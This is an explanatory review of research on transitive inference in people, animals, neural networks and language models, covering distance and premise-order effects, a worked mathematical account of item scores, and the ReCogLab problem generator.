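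People on midazolam remembered fewer names from a list than people on salt water, which shows that the drug had impaired their conscious memory, but they did better on the two untaught pairs. In the first phase of training, they were also better at AB and DE than at BC and CD, while people on salt water showed no reliable difference. This fits the theory, because the inner pairs should benefit most from memorising pairs as units. The evidence for BD, the most important pair, is weak, because the difference on that pair alone gave an F statistic of 4.1, below the usual significance threshold of 4.3 for a sample of this size.

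Greene (2007), in *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus*, objected that midazolam might have worked through other parts of the brain, might not have inactivated the hippocampus at all, and might impair unconscious as well as conscious memory. Frank and his colleagues replied in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* that their argument does not require the drug to spare all unconscious memory, only the gradual learning that depends on the striatum, part of the basal ganglia.

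Studies of brain damage disagree about whether transitive inference depends on the hippocampus. In 1997 Dusek and Eichenbaum found that rats could make transitive choices only if their hippocampal system was intact. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, a recent review, reports that hippocampal damage usually impairs inference but not memory for the premises. But pigeons with hippocampal damage still choose transitively, and Xu and colleagues note that damage limited to the hippocampus does not necessarily impair such choices in people or animals. One study found that patients with hippocampal amnesia did badly, but they had also failed to learn some of the training pairs, so we can conclude little from their scores on the untaught pairs. Frank and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may matter mainly early in training, which could explain some of the disagreement.

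The case for learning without deduction therefore depends more on people's choices than on the drug results. Siemann and Delius found that making the items and relations more concrete led more people to report that they had understood the order, but did not change their accuracy. A modified simple conditioning model could reproduce that accuracy. People who explain the order correctly may therefore have made their choices without using that explanation.

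### Why a score for each item produces a distance effect

Associative models had usually needed some special mechanism, such as value leaking from one item to another, to rank B above D. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) showed in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* that a broad range of ordinary learning methods can do this without one. The simplest case can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

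Suppose that a learner gives each item a score, r, and responds to a pair with the first item's score minus the second's. It chooses the first item if the result is positive. Training pushes the result towards 1 for every adjacent pair in the right order, and towards −1 when the items swap places. Once the learner fits the first two pairs exactly,

r(A) − r(B) = 1 and r(B) − r(C) = 1.

Adding the two equations gives r(A) − r(C) = 2. The learner has never seen A with C, but it must prefer A, and by twice the margin it has for A over B. Each further pair adds 1, so the margin for A over D is 3. Brains and networks are noisy, and noise that reverses a margin of 1 may not reverse a margin of 2, so the learner should make fewer mistakes on distant pairs, which is called the distance effect.

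Many sets of scores satisfy these equations. For five items, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 work, as do 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, and both give the same margins. A learner that keeps its weights small ends up with the first set. This preference for small weights matters more if the network has separate weights for an item on the left and the same item on the right. Such a network could fit every training pair and still choose wrongly between A and C, because nothing in the training pairs ties A's left-hand score to C's right-hand score. The smallest weights that fit the pairs make each item's right-hand score the negative of its left-hand score, which gives a single consistent ranking.

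Most networks also contain units that respond to a particular combination of items. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) measures this with a number α, which Lippl and colleagues had called the conjunctivity factor. When α is 0, the network codes the two items entirely separately. When α is 1, it codes only whole pairs, so it works like a lookup table and has no preference between B and D. In a simple network with one hidden layer, α is typically between 0 and 0.3, and in one common type it is about 0.15.

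Between the extremes, the learner can fit a training pair partly through item scores and partly through a memory for that pair. If it fits all the training pairs exactly with the smallest possible weights, the score of item number j in a list of n is

r(j) = sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)λ) / [sinh((n + 1)λ/2) − sinh((n − 1)λ/2)], where cosh λ = 1/(1 − α).

Here sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. With five items, the formula gives these margins:

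| Pair | Symbolic distance | Items coded separately (α = 0) | Partly pair-specific (α = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CD, DE (trained) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BD | 2 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| AC, CE | 2 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| AD, BE | 3 | 3.00 | 1.54 |
| AE | 4 | 4.00 | 2.16 |

The learner in the last column still gets every untaught pair right. It also shows an end-item effect, with a larger margin for AC and CE than for BD, because the scores are now further apart near the ends of the list than in the middle. But its margin for BD is slightly smaller than for the pairs it was trained on, which breaks the distance effect at the shortest distance. Researchers call this advantage for trained pairs a memorisation effect. With α at 0.05, the margin for BD is 1.51 and the trained pairs are again the hardest. People and animals usually do worst on adjacent pairs, which suggests that they rely mostly on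 item scores. Geerts and colleagues found that small transformers trained on adjacent pairs also show the distance and end-item effects without a clear memorisation effect.

Pair-specific coding is useful when an order has exceptions. *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025) introduced a task to test this. In one version, the learner sees the adjacent pairs of a nine-item list and one further pair in which F beats D. D then beats E, E beats F and F beats D, which no set of scores can represent. A learner that codes items separately gives D, E and F the same score and ranks the rest correctly. With some pair-specific coding, it can also memorise the loop, but the exception lowers the scores of the items before the loop and raises those after it. If the coding is too pair-specific, the learner wrongly ranks G above C.

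Pigeons may have little memory for specific pairs. When experimenters turned a seven-item series into a circle by also training the birds on its first and last items together, the birds could not solve it. In other experiments, people and animals have learned small loops like the one in rock-paper-scissors, so the pigeons' limitation is probably a matter of degree.

The theory also changes how to interpret the overtraining experiments. If a learner with item scores starts from zero and sees only F and G, it raises F to 0.5 and lowers G to −0.5. The margin is then 1, so hundreds more trials would change nothing. A new item starts at 0 and loses to F until training on the other pairs corrects the scores. The students in Jensen and colleagues' experiment briefly showed a similar bias. Lazareva and Wasserman's pigeons had already learned D over E, so this learner would have had nothing to correct.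 The overtraining results therefore count against models that add value with every reward, but not against models that learn only from errors. The monkeys expected new pictures to beat F, which is harder to explain because a learner that starts each list from zero would not favor them.

In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues reached a similar result with least-squares estimation, a standard method for fitting a straight-line rule to data. They made no assumption about order or transitivity, but the fitted rule generalised to untaught pairs and showed a distance effect. When they applied it to single items, it ranked them in order.

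A distance effect in trained-pair data is therefore weak evidence that the learner deliberately arranged the items. Trabasso and Potts were right that the effect counts against chaining premises together when the question is asked, but the ordered line they inferred can arise just from correcting errors on neighbouring pairs. This explanation applies to learning from feedback and does not explain how Xu and colleagues' participants ordered five items after ten seconds of reading.

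### Networks that rearrange an order

The mathematics covers learners whose internal coding of the items stays fixed. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* reports that networks can depart from the usual patterns when they change their coding as they learn.

In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kenneth Kay and his colleagues studied recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that the network can hold information over time. They showed the networks the two items of a pair one after the other, with a gap between them, so a network had to remember the first. They trained networks of 100 units on the adjacent pairs of seven-item lists. Many then got every untrained pair right, but networks also often learned all their training pairs and failed to generalise. Networks without memory,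 which received both items at once, generalised in all 100 runs.

The successful recurrent networks always showed the distance and end-item effects when the experimenters added noise. But some responded faster when an end item came first and others when it came second, which meant they had solved the task in different ways. Kay and his colleagues then ran a large experiment with people, and the results did not fit one class of these networks. A network can therefore show the same distance effect as people but solve the task differently.

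A harder test is to link two orders. Suppose a learner knows A over B over C and, separately, D over E over F, and has scored the items in each list 1, 0 and −1. It then learns that C beats D. If it changes only those two scores, by equal amounts, until C leads D by 1, C rises to 0.5 and D falls to −0.5. This wrongly puts C above B and E above D, and leaves B and E tied at 0. To get all six items in order, the learner has to move the whole first list up and the whole second list down.

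People can combine two separately learned orders after very little exposure to the pair that links them. In 2023 Stephanie Nelli and her colleagues taught people the order of new objects in two separate lists, then showed them how the lists joined. Brain scans before and after showed that activity in frontal and parietal regions had quickly rearranged to fit the combined order. The researchers had to change the standard training method before a neural network could do the same.

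In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Thomas Miconi and Kenneth Kay looked for a mechanism by training networks to learn new lists. The networks had connections that could keep changing while they worked through a list, and long earlier training shaped how those connections changed. Each network then faced eight new items for 30 trials. By the last ten trials, the networks showed strong distance and end-item effects.

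Training produced two strategies. In the better one, a network that sees an item also reactivates the items paired with it on earlier trials, so feedback on one trial can change the scores of items that are not on the screen. Only networks with this strategy could link two lists. Like Betasort, they adjust absent items, but they do so by recalling those items. This mechanism falls between the associative and the cognitive accounts, because the network learns through simple changes to its connections, but its memory of earlier pairs determines what changes.

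### Whether item scores are enough

Accounts based on item scores have explained the learning of single lists well. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* reports that people choose as if they update their opinion of only the winner or only the loser of each pair, and that this apparent bias helps them infer untaught pairs. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* concludes that bees trained on odours choose by the associative strength of each odour. But *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that an associative model could not explain some hens' choices, and suggests that individuals of one species may solve the task differently.

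*Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* reports brain imaging in which people's brain activity reflected the structure of the order even though their choices on untaught pairs were no better than chance. Item scores do not explain this result. If knowing the items' relative values were enough both to build such a representation and to make inferences from it, the representation and correct inferences should have appeared together.

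People may also combine methods. *Learning the order of things* (Markant, 2022) compared models in which people consult a single remembered order with models in which they retrieve premises when asked. Markant fitted both to people's choices and response times and found little sign that anyone relied on retrieval alone. After harder training, however, people used the remembered order for distant pairs and retrieved premises for nearby ones, whose positions they were less sure of.

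## First distance and premise-order tests on language models, from 2023

Kay's and Miconi's networks started with no information about the items, so the experimenters controlled what they learned. Outside researchers lack this control over a large language model because most of its training is finished before they get access. In 2023, they began testing these models for individual effects seen in people, starting with the distance effect for familiar sizes and numbers.

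### Confidence in place of time

A language model's response time depends on how much text it processes, not on how hard the question is. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) therefore measured GPT-3's confidence. GPT-3 calculates a probability for each possible next word, and its confidence was the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, if "yes" is right, and GPT-3 gives it 0.6 and "no" 0.2, its confidence is 0.75.

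Shaki and his co-workers asked GPT-3 whether one animal was bigger, or smaller, than another. One set had seven animals, from ant to whale, that people had rated as increasing in size by fairly even steps. Because GPT-3 gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same text, they asked about each pair in 240 slightly different ways, changing the order of the animals, the comparison word, the punctuation and whether the names were singular or plural. GPT-3's confidence generally rose with the distance in size between the animals.

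GPT-3's confidence in its answers to direct questions about numbers was too high for a distance effect to show. The researchers made the task harder by calling one number x and another y and asking whether x was greater than y. The distance effect then appeared for the numbers one to nine and for hundreds.

The effect was statistically significant, but the tests counted every rewording as a separate observation. The roughly 5,000 answers came from only 21 pairs drawn from seven animals, and the only pair six steps apart was ant and whale. The result is therefore good evidence of how GPT-3 handled these pairs, but weaker evidence of how it handles animal sizes in general.

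The distance effect did not appear for letters of the alphabet, and it reversed for months, with GPT-3 more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. People show the effect even with lists they know by heart. Pliske and Smith's students, who had memorised 12 names in order, compared distant names faster. Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 shows the effect for comparisons of size but not of order.

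The months may be a special case because they form a loop. March comes just before April, but January comes as much before July as after it, so a question about distant months has a less definite answer. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) found some support for this in another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose internal coding of the digits followed their order fairly closely (a correlation of 0.81), while its coding of the months followed the calendar only weakly (0.41). The alphabet doesn't form a loop, though, so a loop can't explain the result for letters.

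### Similarity in place of time

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, examined six models, including BERT and GPT-2, which were small even then. Instead of asking the models questions, they compared the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that the models use to code words. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. The researchers assumed that the more similar two numbers' vectors are, the longer it would take to tell which number is larger.

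On that assumption, all six models showed a distance effect. The similarity between two numbers fell almost in a straight line as the distance between them grew, and the line explained about 95% of the variation on average. People also compare small numbers faster than large ones the same distance apart, and the models showed this effect clearly only for digits. A straight line explained 84% of the variation for digits and between 52% and 60% for number words.

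These percentages are less impressive than they look. Each line was fitted to only eight points, the average similarities at distances 1 to 8. The researchers had also rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1, so the fit doesn't show how large the differences were. When they arranged the nine numbers along a single line by similarity, 2 and 9 were often well out of place.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that a Llama model and a Mistral model coded numbers internally in much the same way but differed in how well they compared them. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times the smaller. The Mistral model was right 50% of the time, even on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because it kept choosing the answer in the same position. Similar vectors are therefore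 a poor substitute for a response time, because a model can have something like a mental number line and not use it to answer.

All of these experiments tested what the models had learned in training, as Moyer and Landauer had tested what people already knew. The experiments gave the models no premises, so they could not test transitive inference. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, uses transitive inference as a case study in applying the methods of animal research to language models. In 2025, Wu and Deng published a conference paper called *Transitive Inference in Large Language Models and Prompting Intervention*. Russin and colleagues later found, across 22 models, that distance mostly makes the problem harder when the premises are in the prompt.

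### Shuffling the rules of a proof

In the best-known test of premise order, *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models logic problems. Each problem listed rules containing invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and some facts about a person called Alice. The model had to prove a conclusion, such as that Alice is wozz, and state which fact or rule it used at each step. The conclusion was always true, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid.

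These are not strictly transitive inference problems, in which the items form a single line. A rule could have up to three conditions ("If kere and riff, then tess"), so a proof could join several branches. But premise order can matter for the same reason in both. If Alice is A, and the rules are "If A then B", "If B then C" and "If C then D", a reader can apply each rule as it comes. If the rules are in the opposite order, the reader can't use the first two until the third shows that Alice is B.

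Chen and colleagues called the first arrangement the forward order and its reverse the backward order. They graded the arrangements in between with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of rules with the forward order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four rules make six pairs. If the second and third rules swap places, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The forward order has a τ of 1 and the backward order has a τ of −1. A τ of 0 means half the pairs are reversed. The researchers used τ values of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.

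They wrote 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. Each problem appeared in all five orders with 0, 5 and 10 irrelevant rules mixed in, for a total of 27,000 prompts. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Google's PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table gives the share of correct proofs for the longest problems, where "shuffled" is the average for the three middle values of τ.

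| Model | Irrelevant rules | Forward | Shuffled | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 96.5% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 80.5% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 10 | 57.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 88.0% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 5 | 64.0% | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 10 | 36.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 30.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 | 16.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

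Every model did best with the forward order, and order mattered more as proofs got longer. With only four rules, all relevant, GPT-4-turbo was right about 99% of the time in any order. On proofs of intermediate length, the accuracy of the two weaker models could fall from over 65% to below 25% when the order changed. Longer proofs were too hard for them in any order.

Irrelevant rules lowered accuracy and increased the effect of order. Shuffling the rules reduced PaLM 2-L's correct answers by about a quarter when every rule was relevant, and by half when there were ten irrelevant rules. In percentage points, the loss was smaller with ten irrelevant rules than with five, but with ten the model failed most problems even in the forward order.

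GPT-4-turbo usually did better with rules in backward order than with shuffled rules, perhaps because backward order suits a proof that works back from the conclusion. PaLM 2-L, however, usually did worst with backward order. Foos and Sabol's students also did badly when a chain ran backwards, so in this respect PaLM 2-L resembled them more than GPT-4-turbo did.

The errors suggest that order lowered accuracy because the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule needed a fact they had not yet established, they often made up the fact. With 12 rules, PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers in the forward order and 30% in the backward order. Another common mistake was to say that the conclusion could not be proved.

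Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models simply overlooked rules in the middle of the prompt. They gave PaLM 2-L ten irrelevant rules and moved the block of relevant ones to the beginning, middle or end. The block's position made almost no difference. With eight relevant rules, the model got 67% or 68% right in every position when the rules were in forward order, and 45% or 46% when they were shuffled.

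### Reordered word problems

They then tried the same thing with arithmetic, rearranging the sentences in problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school math questions, without changing the answers. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. When the sentence about the lost bills was moved to the end, one model subtracted the 10 bills last and answered 290. All four models solved the original problem and failed the new version.

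| Model | Original | Reordered | Reordered, if it had solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 64.9% |

The last column covers only problems that a model had already solved, so it can show losses but not gains. Judging from its scores on the 220 problems, GPT-3.5-turbo failed 52 that it had solved in the original order and solved 18 that it had failed. To help rewrite the problems, the researchers had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, and they used that order if it kept the answer the same. The drop therefore shows that harmful orders exist, but a random rearrangement would probably do less harm.

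### Premises that stay in view

Chen and colleagues concluded that language models are much more susceptible to premise order than people are, but they did not test people on their problems. Their evidence about people came partly from a 1997 study by Girotto and colleagues, who changed whether a rule came before or after a fact. This is a much smaller change than scrambling 12 rules. When Foos and Sabol changed the order of four premises, the share of correct answers fell from 81% to 18%, a larger drop than GPT-4-turbo's.

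The procedures also differ because Foos and Sabol's students had to remember pairs that came every three seconds, while a model has every premise in its prompt throughout. Their closest condition kept the pairs on the screen, which reduced the effect of order but did not remove it. Even then, the screen went blank before the students wrote their answers, so Carroll and Kammann's "open book" test is closer still.

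The premises stay in the prompt, and the experimenter can change their order without changing their wording, so any effect of order can't be due to the premises becoming unavailable. One possible cause is that models such as GPT-4 process text in one direction. Their coding of each word can draw on earlier words but not on later ones, so in the backward order such a model processes "If B then C" before it has met the rule that establishes B. It can go back to that rule when it writes its proof, but the facts these models invented suggest that they often continued down the list. Another possible cause is that most arguments in their training text put the steps in a convenient order. Chen and colleagues mention both possibilities and leave the question open.

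The models that Chen and colleagues tested could also refer back to the steps they had already written, whereas models in most later tests were asked only for a "yes" or "no".

### What later models do

The four models that Chen and colleagues tested are now well behind the best, so their scores are of historical interest. Researchers have since found smaller effects in some tests and inconsistent ones in others.

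Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on conclusions that usually hold but allow exceptions, such as inferring from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies. They also swapped the order of the premises in three kinds of two-premise problem. Without worked examples in the prompt, most models did better on problems like the Tweety one when the fact about the individual came first. With examples, many did better when the generalization came first. In a second kind of problem, the same swap helped the GPT-4o models and hurt the GPT-4 Turbo models.

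The third kind is a chain (sparrows are birds, birds fly, so sparrows fly). Code Llama 13B scored about 80% on it when the more specific premise came first and 0% when it came second. The right answer was always "yes", so a score of 0% means the model said "no" every time. Some of these swings may therefore come from a general bias towards one answer. They can't come from a gap between premises, because the two premises in a chain always share an item.

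Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, came closer to the human experiments. They used three-letter nonsense words, so the same problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Their 13,640 problems covered several relations, including "more than" and "before", with one to five relevant premises and sometimes an irrelevant one. They ran the set once with the premises in a chain and once with them shuffled. The table shows the two sets of problems about orders.

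| Model | More/less, chained | More/less, shuffled | Before/after, chained | Before/after, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 100% | 94.0% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

Raemaekers and colleagues describe performance as robust, which was true of three of the models, but GPT OSS 120B made 43 mistakes in 720 "more than" and "less than" problems when the premises were shuffled and none when they were chained. The problems had at most five relevant premises, which might be too few to show an order effect that appears in longer problems, since GPT-4-turbo had handled four rules in any order. ReCogLab, a program that generates comparison problems, lets researchers vary order and length together.

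On longer or harder puzzles, premise order still affects some models that reason at length before they answer. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that when the clues were shuffled, the score of one such model, QwQ 32B, dropped from 42.5% to 35.8% on family-relationship puzzles and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) also found that order mattered, but shuffling helped in one type of problem, apparently because the original order grouped statements misleadingly. Training can reduce the problem. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which models reasoned better after training on the same problems in several equivalent orders.

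*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) used the longest orders, testing six models on lines of up to 1,024 people and a seventh, GPT-5.4, on lines of up to 2,048. The premises were already shuffled, and shuffling them again changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This suggests that one random order is about as good as another, but it doesn't show how much better the models would do if the premises followed the order of the line. Rewriting every "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5.

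In the same experiment, a newer model, GPT-5.4, was right 77% of the time when it answered at once and 99.9% of the time when it first reasoned at length in writing, averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people and long reasoning, it got 94% right, but only 65% when the researchers reworded and reshuffled the premises. But every question was about the two people at the ends of the line, so a model could answer from a single premise that named one of them.

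## ReCogLab: generating transitive inference problems for language models

Jiang and Zhai could test models on lines of 1,024 people because a program wrote the problems. Google DeepMind had already released a more general program of this kind, which Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) presented in *ReCogLab* at the machine learning conference ICLR. They wanted to let researchers repeat psychologists' experiments on language models without writing each problem by hand, and they used the program to test models from 2024.

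ReCogLab generates four kinds of problem. Comparison problems are transitive inference problems about size, weight or age. Social Network problems describe who is friends with whom, and the model must work out how a message could get from one person to another. The other two kinds are syllogisms and questions about lists of families, such as whether two people share a hobby. Comparison problems are the closest to the human experiments, but the main test of symbolic distance used Social Network problems.

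### How the program builds a problem

Every problem starts as a graph, a set of points joined by links. In a Comparison problem, the points are items, and each link connects a larger item to a smaller one. The researcher can choose a single chain, in which every item has a definite rank, or a random tree, in which the order of items on different branches may be unknown.

Suppose the researcher asks for a chain of five objects, and the program puts them in this order, from largest to smallest: ceiling, banjo, trowel, toy brick, pill. The program writes one sentence for each of the four links, starting with "Ceiling is larger than banjo". It can turn some sentences round, so that this one becomes "Banjo is smaller than ceiling", and it can shuffle them. Then it picks two items and writes a question. The finished problem might be:

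> Trowel is larger than toy brick. Banjo is smaller than ceiling. Pill is smaller than toy brick. Banjo is larger than trowel. Is toy brick larger than banjo?

The answer is no, which the program can check against the graph. Banjo and toy brick are second and fourth in a list of five, so this is the BD question that psychologists have used since Bryant and Trabasso.

A configuration file holds the settings, including the number of items, the order of the premises and the kind of item. A researcher can change one setting and keep the others the same, for example to compare sorted premises with shuffled ones. In Social Network problems, the program can replace plain statements of friendship with sentences such as "Roselyn is like family to Ava", which Liu and colleagues call flavour text. They had Google's Gemini Pro model write 83 such sentences.

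Two people picked at random from a tree are usually close together, so questions about distant pairs are rare. To correct this, the program counts how often it has used each distance. If a new problem's distance is already twice as common as the rarest distance, the program throws the problem away and tries again.

The Comparison examples printed in the paper have 20 items and 19 premises. In one, a model has to infer that a pill is larger than an oyster, and only two of the 19 premises are relevant. In all six printed examples, the items are in alphabetical order from smallest to largest or from youngest to oldest. One list starts with apple and audio interface and ends with watermelon. A model could get all six right by comparing the spelling of the two names. There is no evidence that any model did this, and the problem would not arise where real sizes determine the order, but researchers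 who reuse these settings should check for it.

### New problems from new seeds

A published test may end up in a later model's training data, and the model might then score high from memory. Scores from before and after such a leak are not comparable.

ReCogLab avoids the problem by generating new questions. The researcher gives the program a number called a seed, which determines all its random choices. The same seed and settings give the same questions, and a new seed gives different questions of the same kind. According to Ecosyste.ms' *ReCogLab*, a copy of the project's instructions, reproducing the published questions exactly also requires a particular version of a software library, because the random choices differ between versions.

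This approach works only if scores do not depend much on the seed. To check this, Liu and colleagues generated 30 sets of 200 problems for each of eight Social Network configurations, or 48,000 problems in all. They gave the problems to Gemini Pro, the smaller Gemini Flash, and Gemma-2B, a much smaller model that Google lets anyone download. Each model's scores on the same configuration were similar from set to set. They concluded that researchers can compare results from different seeds.

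By chance alone, the score of a model that gets 70% of such problems right will still vary by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation) between sets of 200, so a gap of a few points between two models means little on sets of that size. The check also covered only Social Network problems, and Liu and colleagues assumed that the result holds for the others.

New seeds stop a model from memorising particular problems, but the model may still be familiar with the format or have learned a shortcut that works on it. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this about their own generator.

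### More items and more text

Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma, Mistral's Mixtral models, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first tried several prompts on 50 practice problems and kept the one that worked best for each model. Some prompts asked for a one-word answer and others told the model to think step by step. Choosing prompts this way gives each model a fair chance, but a difference between two models may partly reflect that one wrote out its reasoning and the other did not.

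Accuracy fell on all four kinds of problem as the number of items grew, though less for stronger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Larger problems are also longer texts, so the models might have had trouble with the length rather than the reasoning. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues lengthened Social Network problems by adding more people to the network, irrelevant sentences about the people already in it, or passages from old novels.

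For the same amount of text, extra people lowered accuracy by far the most. The irrelevant material also lowered it somewhat, but in several models, including Gemini Pro, adding more of the novels made no further difference after a certain point. So length alone does not explain why larger problems are harder. Extra people make the relevant links harder to find, because each new sentence looks like it might matter, and they also make longer paths possible.

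### Distance in a social network

Liu and colleagues next sorted the results by symbolic distance, here the number of friendships linking the two people in the question. They asked for this number in one version and for the exact chain of friends in another, each with and without flavour text.

With ten people in the network, most models did well however many steps separated the two people in the question. In larger networks they answered reliably only up to about six steps. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini Pro on networks of up to 70 people, and adding people did not lower their accuracy further as long as the two people were fewer than six steps apart. When one sentence was enough to answer the question, the models found it almost as well in a long text as in a short one. Accuracy depended more on the number of links to combine than on the number of sentences to search.

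This is the opposite of the classic distance effect. It resembles the results of Carroll and Kammann's "open book" test, in which readers also had the premises in front of them.

But friendship is symmetric (if Anna is Bob's friend, then Bob is Anna's), so it doesn't rank people. It also isn't transitive, since Anna need not be friends with Bob's other friends. The models had to find a path, whereas people in the classic experiments had to say which of two items ranked higher. Knowing roughly where items stand is enough to rank two that are far apart, but it doesn't help much in counting the exact number of steps between two people.

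Any system that follows links one by one should do worse on longer paths, so the result is good evidence that these models needed to combine links. We can infer little from it about how they would handle a ranking. Russin and colleagues also treat it as a finding about other relational problems, not transitive inference.

The paper is also unclear about the shape of the networks. Its appendix describes the graphs in the distance experiment as random trees in one passage and as chains in another. In a chain nobody has more than two friends, so a model can go the wrong way only at the first step, whereas in a tree it may follow several dead-end branches.

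Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and one of the Mixtral models did better when they had to name the chain of friends than when they had to give the number of links. This is surprising because anyone who can name the chain can count its links, so naming it should be at least as hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer answer may be the reason. A model that writes out each friend in turn has a record of its progress, much as it does in a chain of thought. Flavour text lowered accuracy in most models but not in GPT-4o.

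### Sorted, reversed and shuffled premises

To test the effect of premise order, Liu and colleagues used Comparison problems with a single chain of items. The sentences followed the chain from one end to the other, followed it in reverse, or came in random order. In the first two orders, each sentence after the first shared an item with the one before it.

Nearly all the models did noticeably worse with random order than with sorted order. Reverse order also gave better results than random order. Chen and colleagues had found the same with GPT-4-turbo, but not with PaLM 2-L. Backward chains were also hard for Foos and Sabol's students, who recited the string as it grew. A model with all the premises in its prompt does not have to recite them, so it may not matter which end the chain starts from.

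A model could instead answer from position in the text, without ever combining two premises. When the premises are sorted, whichever of two non-neighbouring items appears earlier in the text is always nearer the end of the chain where the text begins. This method works equally well when the order is reversed and fails when the sentences are shuffled, which matches the results. The children who saw Chapman and Lindenberger's sticks in a row used a similar shortcut.

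Liu and colleagues warn that two entirely different mechanisms could produce the same effect, and they do not claim that models and people show such effects for the same reason.

### Premises that contradict common knowledge

ReCogLab's test of congruent and incongruent premises comes from *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). Psychologists had long known that people reason better about familiar, believable situations than about strange or abstract ones, which they call a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models the same new problems to find out whether models show it too. They mainly tested Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

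The easiest problems had a single premise. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas", the participant chose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Only the second follows, although the first is true in the real world. People and models were right nearly every time, and Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of content on accuracy. However, models were generally less confident when the right answer was unbelievable, and also on problems that people took longer to answer.

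Content mattered more in syllogisms. If all students read, and some readers write essays, it does not follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept this argument anyway because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. The models also tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, and both people and models were more accurate when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not.

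The hardest problem was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule. For the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7. Most people choose D and 3. People and models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The larger models did better than people overall and made different mistakes.

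Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance. Models may reproduce human errors from the text they were trained on. Or people and models may both have learned to expect what is usually true, which helps people in everyday life and models in predicting text. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct. Prompts that asked for a chain of thought sometimes reduced the content effect in large models, especially when the prompts included an example of the right kind of reasoning.

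The puddle problem can be solved from one premise, so it involves no transitive inference. Liu and colleagues extended the idea to chains of premises. They collected 540 common objects, such as a fire truck and a shoebox, and had Gemini Pro estimate their size and weight. They ordered the objects by these estimates for congruent problems and reversed the order for incongruent ones. In a third version, they replaced the names with random strings of five letters and digits, such as 3Am4O, which give no information about size.

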